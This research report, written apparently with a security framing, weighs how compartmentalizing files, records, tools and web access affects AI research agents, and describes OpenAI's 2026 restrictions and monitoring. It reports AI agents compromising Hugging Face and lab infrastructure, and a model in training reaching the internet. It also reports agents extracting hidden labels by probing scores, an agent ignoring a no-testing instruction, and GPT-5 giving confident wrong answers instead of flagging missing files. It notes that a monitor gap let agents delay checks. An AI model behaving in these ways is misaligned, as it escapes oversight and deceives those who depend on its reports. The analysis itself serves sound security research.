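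The harm from closing a file also depends on whether the agent notices that something is missing. When Mohammadi and colleagues deleted every file that held a needed fact, Claude Opus reported that it was blocked in all eight runs, Claude Fable in six, Sonnet in two and Haiku in one. GPT-5 in Codex never reported a block and wrote a confident but wrong answer in all eight runs. An agent that reports the problem delays the lab while someone decides whether to grant access, whereas an agent that guesses leaves an error for somebody else to find. These agents had clues that a file was missing, unlike the agent in the `time_limit` example.

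### Where a tight boundary could be nearly free

A narrower view is most likely to be harmless or helpful for self-contained repairs, where the bug report points to the right file and the agent can also see the tests that check the fix. It is also likely to be so for work built on well-known public software, because the model has already learned much of what it would otherwise look up. In a lab, this might include plotting results, maintaining an internal website or fixing a command-line tool. Unrelated fixes should also be safe to divide among agents, as long as each agent can see everything its own fix depends on.

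Work that uses secret code only through a stable interface could also lose little productivity if the agent has an accurate description of that interface. An outdated description may be worse than none. In another experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, agents followed a written coding standard even when the existing code showed a better practice. They used the better practice 100% of the time with a correct standard, 33% with no standard, and never with an outdated one. Somebody would therefore have to update the interface description whenever the hidden code changed.

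Restrictions should probably hide whole files rather than parts of files. An agent has to reproduce exactly the lines it edits. In *Skip the Compressor*, Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found that agents fixed more of 300 recent issues when they saw well-chosen whole files than when they saw the same amount of text as fragments or with parts deleted. Blacking out a few secret lines in a file could therefore hurt more than moving them into a separate file behind an interface.

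A tight boundary would reduce productivity most in research on the secret technique itself. An agent has to read a training recipe to improve it, so the lab must either put the agent inside the boundary or do without its help.

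## What do agents lose without past experiments, internal discussions and data?

A lab's record of what it has tried is spread across experiment logs, chat messages and colleagues' experimental branches (separate working copies of the code). In published tests, agents without such a record usually did worse, with losses ranging from under 2% to more than half.

In February 2026 Karel D'Oosterlinck described using Codex at OpenAI to run one-off experiments in parts of the codebase he didn't know. In his account, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent did nearly all the preparation. Limiting the agent to need-to-know information would affect each step differently.

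| What Codex did | Effect of need-to-know |
|---|---|
| Searched Slack channels and read related discussions | Fails for every channel closed to the agent |
| Fetched colleagues' experimental branches | Fails if a branch belongs to another compartment |
| Copied useful changes from those branches | Fails, though the agent could try to rebuild a change from a description |
| Wrote notes that linked each fact to its source | Works, but the notes cover only what the agent could open |
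| Connected the experiment to the existing code | Works if the experiment touches only open code |
| Chose the experiment's settings | Works, but with more guessing |

D'Oosterlinck used the agent this way when working outside his own area, where a need-to-know rule would normally deny access. An agent without access to Slack would also lose most of the internal discussion. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, a former employee recalls that everything at the company ran on Slack and that they received only about ten emails in their whole time there.

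This is one researcher's description of work that went well. It includes no failure rate and no comparison with an agent that had less access, so measuring the loss requires experiments.

### How a record of past experiments helps

Most experiments fail, and a record of the failures stops agents from repeating them. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents ran 1,197 trials to improve three recipes for training small models. The system kept only 45 of the changes. Of the remaining trials, 592 ran properly but didn't help, and 560 crashed or broke a rule, such as a limit on size or running time. An agent that sees only the final recipes learns nothing about these 1,152 unsuccessful trials.

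A record of past experiments also provides good starting settings. An agent that knows which learning rate worked last month can start there instead of searching again.

Some techniques help only in combination, and agents can learn this from a record of past experiments. In one of Ning's experiments, an agent found a faster way to run part of the model, which left unused time in the fixed training budget. Later agents saw this in the record and used the spare time to train on more text, which raised the score.

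An agent without access to records of past work also can't tell whether its result is new. If it rediscovers a trick that another team already uses or has rejected, someone with wider access has to notice.

Agents may need more than a bare list of results. *AReaL-RSI* (2026), which describes a system for sharing findings between research agents, argues that a finding is useful only if the recipient can judge whether it applies. The system's records therefore separate the observed result from its interpretation, and include the tested conditions and remaining uncertainty. For example, "Dropout didn't help" is much more useful with the model size and amount of training data attached.

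An agent loses more from a missing record when the work behind it takes more compute to repeat. Each trial in Ning's largest experiment took at most ten minutes on eight chips, so an agent could redo all 900 in no more than 1,200 chip-hours. A lab's large training runs use far more compute, and an agent outside the compartment couldn't simply rerun them.

### AlphaEvolve's early ablations

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), from Google, reports an early test of this kind of restriction. In its system, language models repeatedly rewrite a program and an automatic test scores each version. A database keeps the versions so the models can build on the good ones.

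The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time. In a variant called "no evolution", the model received the same initial program every time and never saw an earlier attempt. In another, "no context in the prompt", it could see earlier attempts but got no explicit background on the problem.

They tested both variants on two mathematical tasks: finding ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, and working on the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere without overlapping. They ran each variant three times and plotted its average score against the share of the computing budget it had used. The full system did better than both variants on both tasks.

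*AlphaEvolve* reports these results only as curves, so the percentage loss can't be calculated precisely. The "no evolution" test is also harsher than compartmentalizing information in a lab, because it hides even the system's own progress, while a restricted agent could still build on its own work. The test was too mild in another way, because the models had probably learned much of the relevant mathematics from public sources.

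*CodeEvolve* (2025) repeated the "no evolution" test with an open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. On one task, packing 32 circles into a square, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result.

The quality of the past work an agent sees seems to matter more than whether it also sees the scores. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) compared showing a model its best past programs without their scores with showing it randomly chosen past programs with their scores. Performance collapsed with the random programs. This suggests that compartments could hurt an agent outside them even if it sees plenty of history, because they might hide the best past work.

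*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) provides some evidence against putting much weight on any of these systems. It found that simple and complex search methods did about equally well on mathematical bounds when they searched the same space of possible programs, and that the choice of space mattered far more. Someone who knows the problem well usually makes that choice, so hiding a lab's history could do more damage when the space is chosen than during the search itself.

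### Tests on machine-learning research

Ning's experiment was closer to a lab's own work. The agents tried to improve a small language model in Parameter Golf, a contest that limits the model to 16 megabytes and its training to ten minutes. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so a lower score is better. The researchers ran 200 trials with a shared record of hypotheses, code changes, results and crashes, and 200 without it.

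With the record, the agents made 16 successive improvements and improved the score by 0.73%, from 1.0810 to 1.0731. Without it, they made three and improved the score by 0.33%, a gain 55% smaller. A single agent that could see its own record improved the score by 0.52% in the same number of trials. The researchers appear to have run each version only once, so chance could account for some of the difference.

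*MLEvolve* (2026) tested memory on data-science competitions from Kaggle, using Gemini 3.1 Pro. The full system won a medal in 18 of 22 competitions, and in 15 without its memory, which consisted of a library of suitable models for each type of task and a log of what the system had tried. On a separate set of nine competitions, the full system won six medals, and four when either part of the memory was removed. It won only three when the agent couldn't look back at the recent steps in its current line of work. These are differences of only two or three competitions, but they suggest that an agent's own recent history matters most, and a compartment would normally not restrict access to that history.

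Background knowledge had a similar effect on work with biology software. In *AblateCell* (2026), an agent had to reproduce published models of cells and test which of their components mattered. Removing the domain knowledge its developers had supplied cut its success rate from 89% to 70% and lengthened each job from 45 minutes to 58.

In *CORAL* (2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.6 kept a folder of past attempts, written notes and reusable scripts. One folder of notes was titled "what NEVER worked". When the researchers disabled notes and scripts, a program the agent was trying to speed up took 1,601 processor cycles instead of 1,350, about 19% more. Scores on two other tasks fell by only 3 to 4%. The loss was largest where the notes recorded insights about the hardware that were hard to get, and smaller on a more routine task, where the notes were often a log of changed settings.

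D'Oosterlinck habitually takes code from colleagues' branches, and the agents in *CORAL* also built on each other's code. When four agents worked on the speed task together, 36% of attempts started from another agent's code. Of those attempts, 17% produced an improvement, compared with 9% of all attempts, and they accounted for two-thirds of the new records. However, the agents probably chose the most promising code to build on, so the borrowing may not explain the whole difference.

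Sharing can save time as well. *Learning to Share* (2026) gave parallel teams of agents a shared memory as they answered general-assistant questions. With five teams, accuracy rose from 25.4% to 31.6% and the average time fell from about 34 minutes to 21. The teams saved time by not redoing each other's work, which would also matter in a lab, although these questions aren't research.

### Results without the discussion

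A lab might let agents see each other's results but not the conversation about them. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) tested something close to this with teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents. In the full team, the agents shared their results, best program and list of dead ends, and criticised each other's proposals in a forum. One variant removed the comments but kept the shared results. Another isolated the agents, so each saw only its own work. All three had the same total computing budget.

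| Task | Full team | Results but no comments | Isolated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a drug blocks a heart channel (higher is better) | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Predicting communication between cells (higher is better) | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins (higher is better) | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Training a small language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

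Isolation lowered the score by less than 2% on the heart-channel task and by more than half on the cell-communication task. On the language-model task, the closest to a lab's work, the isolated agents' improvement over the starting score of 0.998 was about 28% smaller than the full team's.

On two of the four tasks, agents with results but no comments did worse than isolated agents. The whole team may have followed a shared result in the wrong direction, and without criticism no agent noticed the mistake. The difference could also be noise, because the comparison gives only one score for each combination, with no margin of error. If the effect is real, giving agents the experiment logs but not the discussion could sometimes be worse than withholding both.

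Another of Gao's experiments shows that knowing what has failed doesn't necessarily give an agent better ideas. A team and a single agent both started from an already improved language-model recipe, with the same list of failed approaches. The team found seven further improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100. The single agent kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values.

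### How agents search the record

Anthropic's work on automated alignment researchers hints at what kind of access works best. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

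The agents shared findings through a forum and could download each other's code. During development, the researchers tried letting agents search a database of the findings by keyword, query a more flexible search service, or browse a full copy in their own workspace. The full copy worked best. Agents tended to send keyword-like queries even to the flexible service, whereas browsing led them to findings they wouldn't have known to look for.

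This comparison was informal, and the researchers say they didn't validate it at full scale. But it suggests that agents with only brokered access would miss useful findings, because they can't request a result they don't know exists.

### Could isolation produce more varied ideas?

Agents that share everything can end up trying the same thing. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four Claude Opus 5.5 agents turned a raw language model into a useful assistant over 104 hours, sharing notes, results and trained models. All four settled on the same public collection of reasoning examples within the first hour, and dropped the alternatives they tried later because these scored lower.

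Separating agents into compartments may only partly prevent this convergence. In experiments on opinions, *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) found that groups of agents lost more of their diversity of opinion when they interacted than when each worked alone. But the isolated agents still lost 44% of their diversity, so much of the convergence came from the model itself. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest that their result arose because four copies of one model start with the same knowledge and habits. Separating the copies wouldn't remove those similarities.

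*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found no noticeable benefit from mixing different models in groups of interacting agents.

Agents did much better when Wen and colleagues assigned each one a different direction. They explored a wider range of methods, improved faster and reached a higher final score than a team that chose its own directions. Both teams could share their findings, so the variety didn't require keeping findings secret.

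*The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026), a mathematical analysis, finds that restricting communication can preserve diversity, but only by withholding information. In its main model, adding uninformed explorers to an informed group isn't worthwhile. It recommends pooling the information and then deliberately dividing up the projects.

Assigning tasks to agents also prevents some duplicated work that a shared log doesn't. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) examined a run of the CORAL system in which two agents with the same notes both built the same two features within 13 minutes. For the first feature, neither attempt was visible when the other began. For the second, one agent had announced its plan, but the other would have seen it only by rereading the right note.

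Even if isolation makes ideas more varied, that variety hasn't yet led to better results in research tests. In *CORAL*, four agents that shared information beat the best of four independent runs on all three tasks. Their strategies still remained fairly different, and more than half of the terms describing each agent's strategies were unique to that agent.

Agents also benefit from reading other groups' work. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), an early test, agents developed ways of prompting a model to solve mathematics problems. Their methods improved on the baseline by 11.4% when the agents could read their own earlier papers, and by 13.7% when several groups of agents shared their papers.

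### What an agent can do without the data

Training data is a separate case, because an agent can do a lot of useful work on data it has never read. A lab could give it a schema, which lists the fields in each record and their types, so that it can write code to load, sort and filter the records. A small sample would also show it the typical length and formatting of the text. With synthetic data, meaning artificial records in the same format, it can run the whole process and check the speed.

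Some work needs even less. Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a calculation in the training of its Gemini models, and the real data it needed was the sizes of the matrices that engineers were multiplying. The calculation became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also improved how Google assigns jobs to machines. A simulator containing records of the company's past workloads scored each proposal, so AlphaEvolve could use the scores to improve its program. The new method recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

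An agent has a harder time diagnosing problems in data it can't see. OpenAI's *From hypothesis to dashboard in an hour* (2026) describes how the researcher Aidan McLaughlin uses Codex to turn training data into interactive displays that reveal hidden patterns and suggest new training techniques. An agent with only the schema could build such a display, but a person with access to the data would have to look at it.

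A sample can easily miss rare faults. If one record in 10,000 is corrupt, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one (1 − 0.9999^1,000). Duplicates are even harder to find. Suppose a million documents include 1,000 that appear twice. A 1% sample has about a one-in-10,000 chance of including both copies of any given document, so on average it would contain 0.1 of the 1,000 pairs. Samples can also miss test questions that have leaked into the training data, because finding the overlap requires comparing both collections in full.

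Synthetic data contains only the faults that its maker thought to include. Wen and colleagues tried to remove misleading patterns from their test data, but the agents still found some. In the mathematics problems, the most frequent answer was often the correct one. In the coding problems, the agents worked out which solutions came from the same model, and some models were right more often than others. Nobody on the team had predicted these patterns, so the team's own synthetic data probably wouldn't have contained them.

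A method developed on substitute data can also fail on the data it is meant for. Wen and colleagues took one of their agents' best methods, which had scored 0.78 on public data, and tried it with Anthropic's production data and a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. It gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. The method needed the model to have clear preferences between pairs of answers, but those preferences were too weak on the production data. The data may not fully explain the failure, because the researchers suspect they measured the preferences badly, and the change of model may also have mattered.

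Agents with full access to the data can still miss its faults. Zhou's agents could read all their training data, and they caught problems of format, length and difficulty but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. A modest sample would reveal many of the faults they did catch. For agents like these, hiding most of the data might do less harm than the list of possible faults suggests, but the harm would grow if later models became better at checking answers.

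Letting an agent test its work against hidden data also gives it a way to recover some of that data. Wen and colleagues kept the correct labels outside the agents' workspaces and returned only an overall score for each set of predictions. The agents recovered the labels for the questions they were least sure about by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose or fell.

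## What do agents lose without code execution, search tools or the internet?

Agents that can't run code fix almost as many ordinary bugs as agents that can, and web search made no measurable difference on a set of hard engineering and machine-learning tasks. The loss is probably much larger when the work depends on the result of an experiment, as AI research usually does.

With code execution, an agent that expects a change to speed up training can run it and measure the speed. With search tools, it can find things it doesn't know to ask for, such as a third piece of code that calls `time_limit`. The internet gives it access to documentation and papers, including those that appeared after the model's training ended. The tools also differ in how much they expose secrets, since a query to an outside search engine can reveal what a lab is working on, while a test on a sealed machine reveals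 nothing to outsiders.

### Fixing bugs without running code

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2026) tested agents on 200 bug fixes from SWE-bench, the larger collection that SWE-bench Verified comes from. In one condition, the agents could run any code. In another, the researchers told them not to run tests or project scripts, and did not install the other software each project needed. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 fixed 65.5% of the bugs with execution and 63.5% without. Codex with GPT-5.2 fixed 74% with execution and 73.5% without. Without execution, Claude Code used 56 to 62% fewer tokens and took about half the time, whereas Codex saved little.

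Across both agents, 21 attempts succeeded only with execution and 16 only without it. If the attempts were independent, the true effect of the ban could range from a gain of about 2 percentage points to a loss of about 4. Claude Code sometimes ignored the instruction and ran tests anyway. When the researchers blocked the test commands outright on 100 of the bugs, the agent fixed 63, compared with 67 when it could run anything.

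Execution may have helped so little because the agents could usually find the fault by reading. On the bugs that an agent fixed both with and without execution, it edited a correct file more than 95% of the time in each condition. The agents' own tests also missed many mistakes. An agent that misunderstands a bug can write a test that the wrong fix passes. Among the bugs that Claude Code failed to fix in both conditions, it had usually run tests after editing, and in 81% of those cases at least one run had passed. The figure for Codex was 100%.

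*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) describes a similar result from another study, in which prompting agents to do more or less testing changed their success by at most 2.6 points.

### Why research needs execution more

Lin and colleagues limit their conclusion to bug repair, and suggest that other work, such as performance tuning, may need execution. A bug report describes what the program should do, so a good model can often work out a fix by reasoning. Nobody can tell whether a new training recipe will work by reading the code. Without execution, the agents in Ning's experiment would have had to identify the useful changes, about one in 27, by reasoning alone.

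*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026) gives a partial measure of how much code execution helps with such work. It gave 14 models 26 long tasks, such as training a small language model to solve chess puzzles, designing an aircraft and speeding up a database. Each model attempted each task eight times. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of the best achievable result.

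On 21 of the tasks, the researchers could score every attempt on both visible examples, which the agent could test against, and hidden ones. On the hidden examples, a randomly chosen attempt averaged 25.8, the attempt with the best visible score averaged 32.2, and the attempt with the best hidden score averaged 38.0. On two tasks that involved writing fast programs for graphics chips, choosing by visible score did as well as choosing by hidden score.

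An agent that can't run its work has no such score for choosing between finished attempts. The 6.4 points reflect only that choice, but execution also guides the steps within each attempt, so losing it altogether would probably reduce performance much more.

Models can still misjudge their performance when they can execute code. They scored 18 points higher on the visible examples than on the hidden ones, and they overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points on average.

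### Fewer tools, similar answers

A lab could also remove an agent's specialised tools and leave a general one. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) tested three sets of tools in July 2026. The first was the agent's normal set, with separate tools for searching, reading and editing files. The second removed the editing tools but kept the command line and the reading tools. The third replaced everything with `execute_code`, which runs scripts the agent writes.

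Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 used each set on 100 bug fixes in existing repositories and on 93 self-contained computing tasks, such as data analysis. The table compares `execute_code` alone with whichever of the other two sets was cheaper.

| Tasks | Agent | Change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Claude Code | None | −25% |
| Computing | Codex | +2.5 points | −7% |
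| Bug fixes | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14% |
| Bug fixes | Codex | +0.3 points | −20% |

None of the differences in success was statistically significant. Of the cost differences, only the 25% and 20% savings were significant. On the bug fixes, Codex saved money by combining several lookups in one script and printing less output. Claude Code had to write a script for every edit, which took 40% more output. Its extra cost was only 4% on the bugs it usually fixed with each of the three sets. Much of the extra cost therefore came from long attempts that failed.

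Specialised tools mattered more for older models. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which purpose-built file tools raised success by 10.7 points over a plain command line. A later agent with only a command line solved more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified.

All three sets of tools included code execution, so the experiment doesn't measure what agents lose without it. It does suggest that a lab can give an agent fewer tools without making it much less capable. But removing tools does little to protect secrets, because an agent with no file-reading tool can read the same files with a script. To protect them, the lab has to restrict access to the files and network connections themselves.

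### Giving the agent code instead of tools

An agent can work without tools if it gets enough code at the start. Hrubec and Cito (2026), in *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification*, rebuilt such a system from a published description. The model sees the bug report and a list of the repository's files, then ranks the files by how relevant their names look. The system loads the files in that order, up to 100,000 tokens, and the model writes its fix in one reply. The model can't open another file or run a test, but it gets up to five more tries if its reply has the wrong format.

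With GPT-5-mini, the system solved 50% of SWE-bench Verified. The original study had reported 50.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The system solved 65% of the bugs that engineers expected to fix within 15 minutes, 19% of those they expected to take one to four hours, and none of the longer ones. Hrubec and Cito didn't run GPT-5-mini with tools on the same bugs, so their result doesn't show how much tools would have helped.

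Models did far worse in Raju's similar experiment. Raju tested different models, and their edits relied on line numbers, which were often wrong. In Hrubec and Cito's system, the model instead quotes the code to be replaced.

The system works because a large context window can partly replace search. With 100,000 tokens, the loaded text included about 91% of the files that needed changes, compared with less than 70% with 20,000 tokens. Without a search tool to find the right file, an agent needs a lot of surplus code in its context to be reasonably sure of having it.

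This exchange helps a lab contain a model, because a model that can only return text has fewer ways to break out of its environment than one that runs commands. But it also makes secrecy harder, because the prompts averaged about 90,000 tokens, nearly all of it code, even though most fixes in this benchmark change a single file.

Hrubec and Cito also shrank the code by removing comments, shortening names and deleting import statements, among other changes. This cut the text by 42%, but the success rate fell from 50% to 38%. In a smaller test with GPT-4.1, removing only the comments lowered the success rate from 46% to 45%. A lab might be able to remove notes that explain why a technique works without much loss, though a single run on 100 bugs is weak evidence.

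OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a good measure of frontier models, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A model that remembers a fix doesn't need to search or run tests, so the benchmark probably makes tools look less useful than they would be on a lab's private code. The same problem affects the bug fixes that Lin's and Yang's teams used.

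### Working without the web

Cole and colleagues ran five models on their 26 tasks with and without web search, eight times each way. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.003 higher with search, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.018. The agents had used the web in 13% of the runs where it was available, so the researchers told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to research earlier work on five of the tasks before writing any code. The agents searched in 79 of these 80 runs, but their average score was the same as in runs with a matching instruction and no web access.

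The agents mostly knew the relevant methods already. Of the 180 ideas from the web that reached a final solution, 132 also appeared in the same model's offline runs. Useful searches often supplied small facts. In one run, an agent that had planned a faster program looked up the exact syntax of a chip instruction and had the program working nine minutes later.

The effect may well be larger in a lab. The benchmark accepted a task only if adapting public work still left substantial engineering to do, which excluded tasks where a search could find most of the answer. The five models came out between August and October 2026, so they had probably missed less than a year of new papers. Neither group could download software, another ability an agent loses when a lab cuts its connection. The searches used a saved copy of the web from 1 October 2026, similar to the offline copy OpenAI adopted, so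 the test doesn't measure what the live web would add.

Web access helps much more when a task depends on a fact the model doesn't know. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), search raised GPT-5.4 Mini's score on questions about shipping rules from 32% to 82%. The closest equivalents in AI research might be checking last month's papers or looking up a name that changed in a new version of a software library, as in many of the *DepRepair* cases.

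Web search can also make an agent less accurate. *TimeSeek* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions, where recent news matters. Search improved every model's accuracy on average, but reduced it in six of 50 combinations of model and forecasting date.

A lab may be able to allow only some web access. *EverydayBench* (2026) gave Codex 25 everyday digital tasks, once with search only and once with full use of a computer, including websites that needed clicking and typing. Codex passed 32% both times, although 25 tasks are too few to detect a modest difference.

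Restricting the web during a model's training may matter more. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found that small research agents trained on a static or simulated web did worse than those trained on the live web. The comparison covered systems from different teams, so other design choices may explain part of the gap.

### When the assistant has to be local

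An AI code assistant on a vendor's servers receives the code it works on, so anyone who breaks into the vendor's systems might be able to read it. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ban all AI code assistants that don't run locally. They also require networks with no outside connection for production work on secret techniques, which would cut off a vendor's assistant anyway.

A leading AI lab can comply by running its own best model inside each compartment, so its agents lose no capability. But under ISL4, the lab should also share as few resources as possible between compartments, so chips reserved for one may sit idle while another needs more. It must also guard more copies of the model's weights, and stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

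An organisation without its own model, such as a university group or a small company, would have to use one whose weights it can download. Cole and colleagues' scores give a rough estimate of how much worse its agents would perform. The last three models in the table come from Chinese companies that have released the weights of earlier models, and the estimate assumes that an outside organisation could run these three locally too.

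| Model | All 26 tasks | Six machine-learning tasks | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6 | 60.2 | $105 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.2 | 43.2 | $235 |
| Kimi K3.1 | 13.6 | 18.1 | $21 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12.4 | 18.7 | $1.37 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.8 | 17.9 | $25 |

Switching from Claude Fable 5.2 to the best of the last three would lower the overall score by about 75%, from 54.6 to 13.6, and the score on machine-learning tasks by about 69%. With one thirty-second of the time limit, or 15 minutes for a typical eight-hour task, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.7, more than any of the three scored with the full time.

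Making more attempts with a cheap model closes only part of the gap. Even if someone could always pick the best of its eight attempts, DeepSeek would score 23.4, less than half of Fable's average.

The penalty for using a local model is probably smaller on routine work, because Cole and colleagues kept only tasks that leading models found hard. On the more ordinary programming tasks in *ContextBench*, the downloadable model Devstral 2 solved about a quarter fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both models are now old. The penalty may therefore range from about a quarter on routine coding to about three-quarters on the hardest engineering. An organisation could limit the loss by using the local model only inside the compartment and a vendor's model for everything else.

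## What did OpenAI's security restrictions of 2026 cost its research?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for about 25 days in total and delayed parts of the development and release of its Astra model. But most of the chips that Astra lost in August went to other models within a week. No published figure appears to show how much research the company lost. Because the restrictions were for containment, they are only indirect evidence of how much compartments reduce research productivity.

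The restrictions came after OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face and the company's own research infrastructure in July, evidence emerged in August that Astra might be capable of serious cyberattacks without human help, and a model in training reached the internet on 20 September.

### From July to October

Most of the restrictions affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. When a task involves programming, the model runs its code in a container, an environment isolated from the rest of the system. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that provided containers for training, so models could no longer attempt these tasks. It then restored the service with significant new limits. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows, according to OpenAI's September report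 on research acceleration.

The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while other research continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

On 7 August OpenAI introduced stricter rules for Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. Internal work with Astra that didn't meet the rules had to stop. On 18 August many Astra and cybersecurity workloads were still on hold, as was the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

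OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the first recovery date, 28 August, when the company restarted a large run, apparently the same one. That run had therefore waited at least ten days, or 39 if the delay began with the July shutdown. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. OpenAI had prioritized safety and alignment work when moving workloads to the new environments, so small exploratory experiments may have waited longest.

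The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. 林 (2026) reports in a Taiwanese news article, *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外*, that frontier reinforcement learning and internal inference (running models inside the company) both restarted that day. If the paused inference included the coding agents that researchers use every day, this pause probably disrupted ordinary research more than the first.

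If required compute halves every eight months, as in the trend described earlier, a lab that made no progress for 25 days would need about 7% more compute than if it had kept going (2^(25/243) ≈ 1.07). OpenAI's loss could have been smaller, because it didn't stop all research during the pauses, or larger, because some delays lasted longer than the pauses.

### Where Astra's chips went

OpenAI measured the effect of the August rules by tracking how many chips it allocated to each class of model in a set of reinforcement learning workloads. In the week after 7 August, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, on top of the drop in July. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the Astra decline.

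These figures also reveal how large the two groups were. If A is the Astra-class allocation before the change and B is the allocation to all other models, then

0.172B = 0.85 × 0.592A

so B was about 2.9 times A. Of every 100 chips in these workloads, Astra-class models had about 25 and lost 15. Other models gained 13, so the total fell by only about 2.

OpenAI interprets this as substitution, meaning researchers who could no longer use the chips for Astra found other uses for them. Anecdotes from inside the company support this. But teams had been rebuilding their workflows since 20 July, so work on other models might have grown that week anyway. A busy lab also usually has jobs waiting for chips, and those jobs would fill any free capacity whether or not they were important.

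The 59.2% fall may also overstate how much Astra research stopped. Between 20 July and 6 August, most Astra-class computing went to runs that tested the new safety and security measures. Some of the later decline may have occurred because those tests had finished.

### Why busy chips can hide lost research

Allocated compute is an input to research, and a chip counts the same whether the experiment on it is important or trivial. If the substitute work was worth half as much per chip as the Astra work, the 13 chips that moved would be worth only 6.5 chips of Astra work, and the lab would have lost the equivalent of 8 or 9 chips out of every 100. The loss would be about 2 chips if the substitute work was just as valuable, and 15 if it was worthless.

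The substitute work was probably worth less, because researchers presumably had a reason to choose Astra for those jobs. The loss would depend on the job. A researcher could learn nearly as much by testing a new training method on another model, but no other model could be substituted when the job was to train Astra itself.

In August OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had taken substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It didn't give the cost in money or the delay in days. Such cost and delays can occur even if the total number of allocated chips barely changes, because a lab can keep its chips busy while its most important project waits and its engineers spend weeks moving workloads.

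Some of that engineering won't have to be repeated unless the rules change. Other work is likely to recur. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would take staff time on every such run.

According to the September report, the number of experiments per active experimenter rose despite the restrictions, and in August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. It might have risen further without the restrictions, because the company's supply of compute had grown and researchers were using coding agents more. The measure may also have left out researchers whose experiments were all on hold, which would raise the average. It also counts experiments regardless of size or value,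 so it could rise if researchers replaced a few large Astra runs with many small ones.

### The cost of monitoring

In August, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored, though this varied substantially between workloads. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and reasoning.

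For every 100 units of compute a lab uses to run a monitored model, it therefore uses about 20 more to check it. With a fixed amount of compute, the lab could run the model about 17% less (1 − 100/120). The loss across the whole company would be smaller, because the 20% doesn't apply to unmonitored inference or to the calculations that update a model's weights. For example, if inference used 60% of the compute in a training run, monitoring all of that inference would add 12% to the compute the run needs.

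The new system applied to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. From 7 August it also applied to all other use of Astra with tools. The earlier monitoring had covered less. In a test of OpenAI's July system cited by 林, the evaluation group METR found that some monitors ran only when an agent handed control back to its user, so an agent could delay the check by continuing to work. Checking every token closes that gap but presumably costs more.

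The 20% estimate doesn't account for interruptions. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. By November the company could also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and its monitoring automatically stopped a job if it detected that the model had reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Faster stops limit the damage from a real escape but leave less time to recognise a false alarm before it interrupts an experiment. The research time lost depends on the false-alarm rate, which OpenAI's August announcement doesn't give.

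### Training on a saved copy of the web

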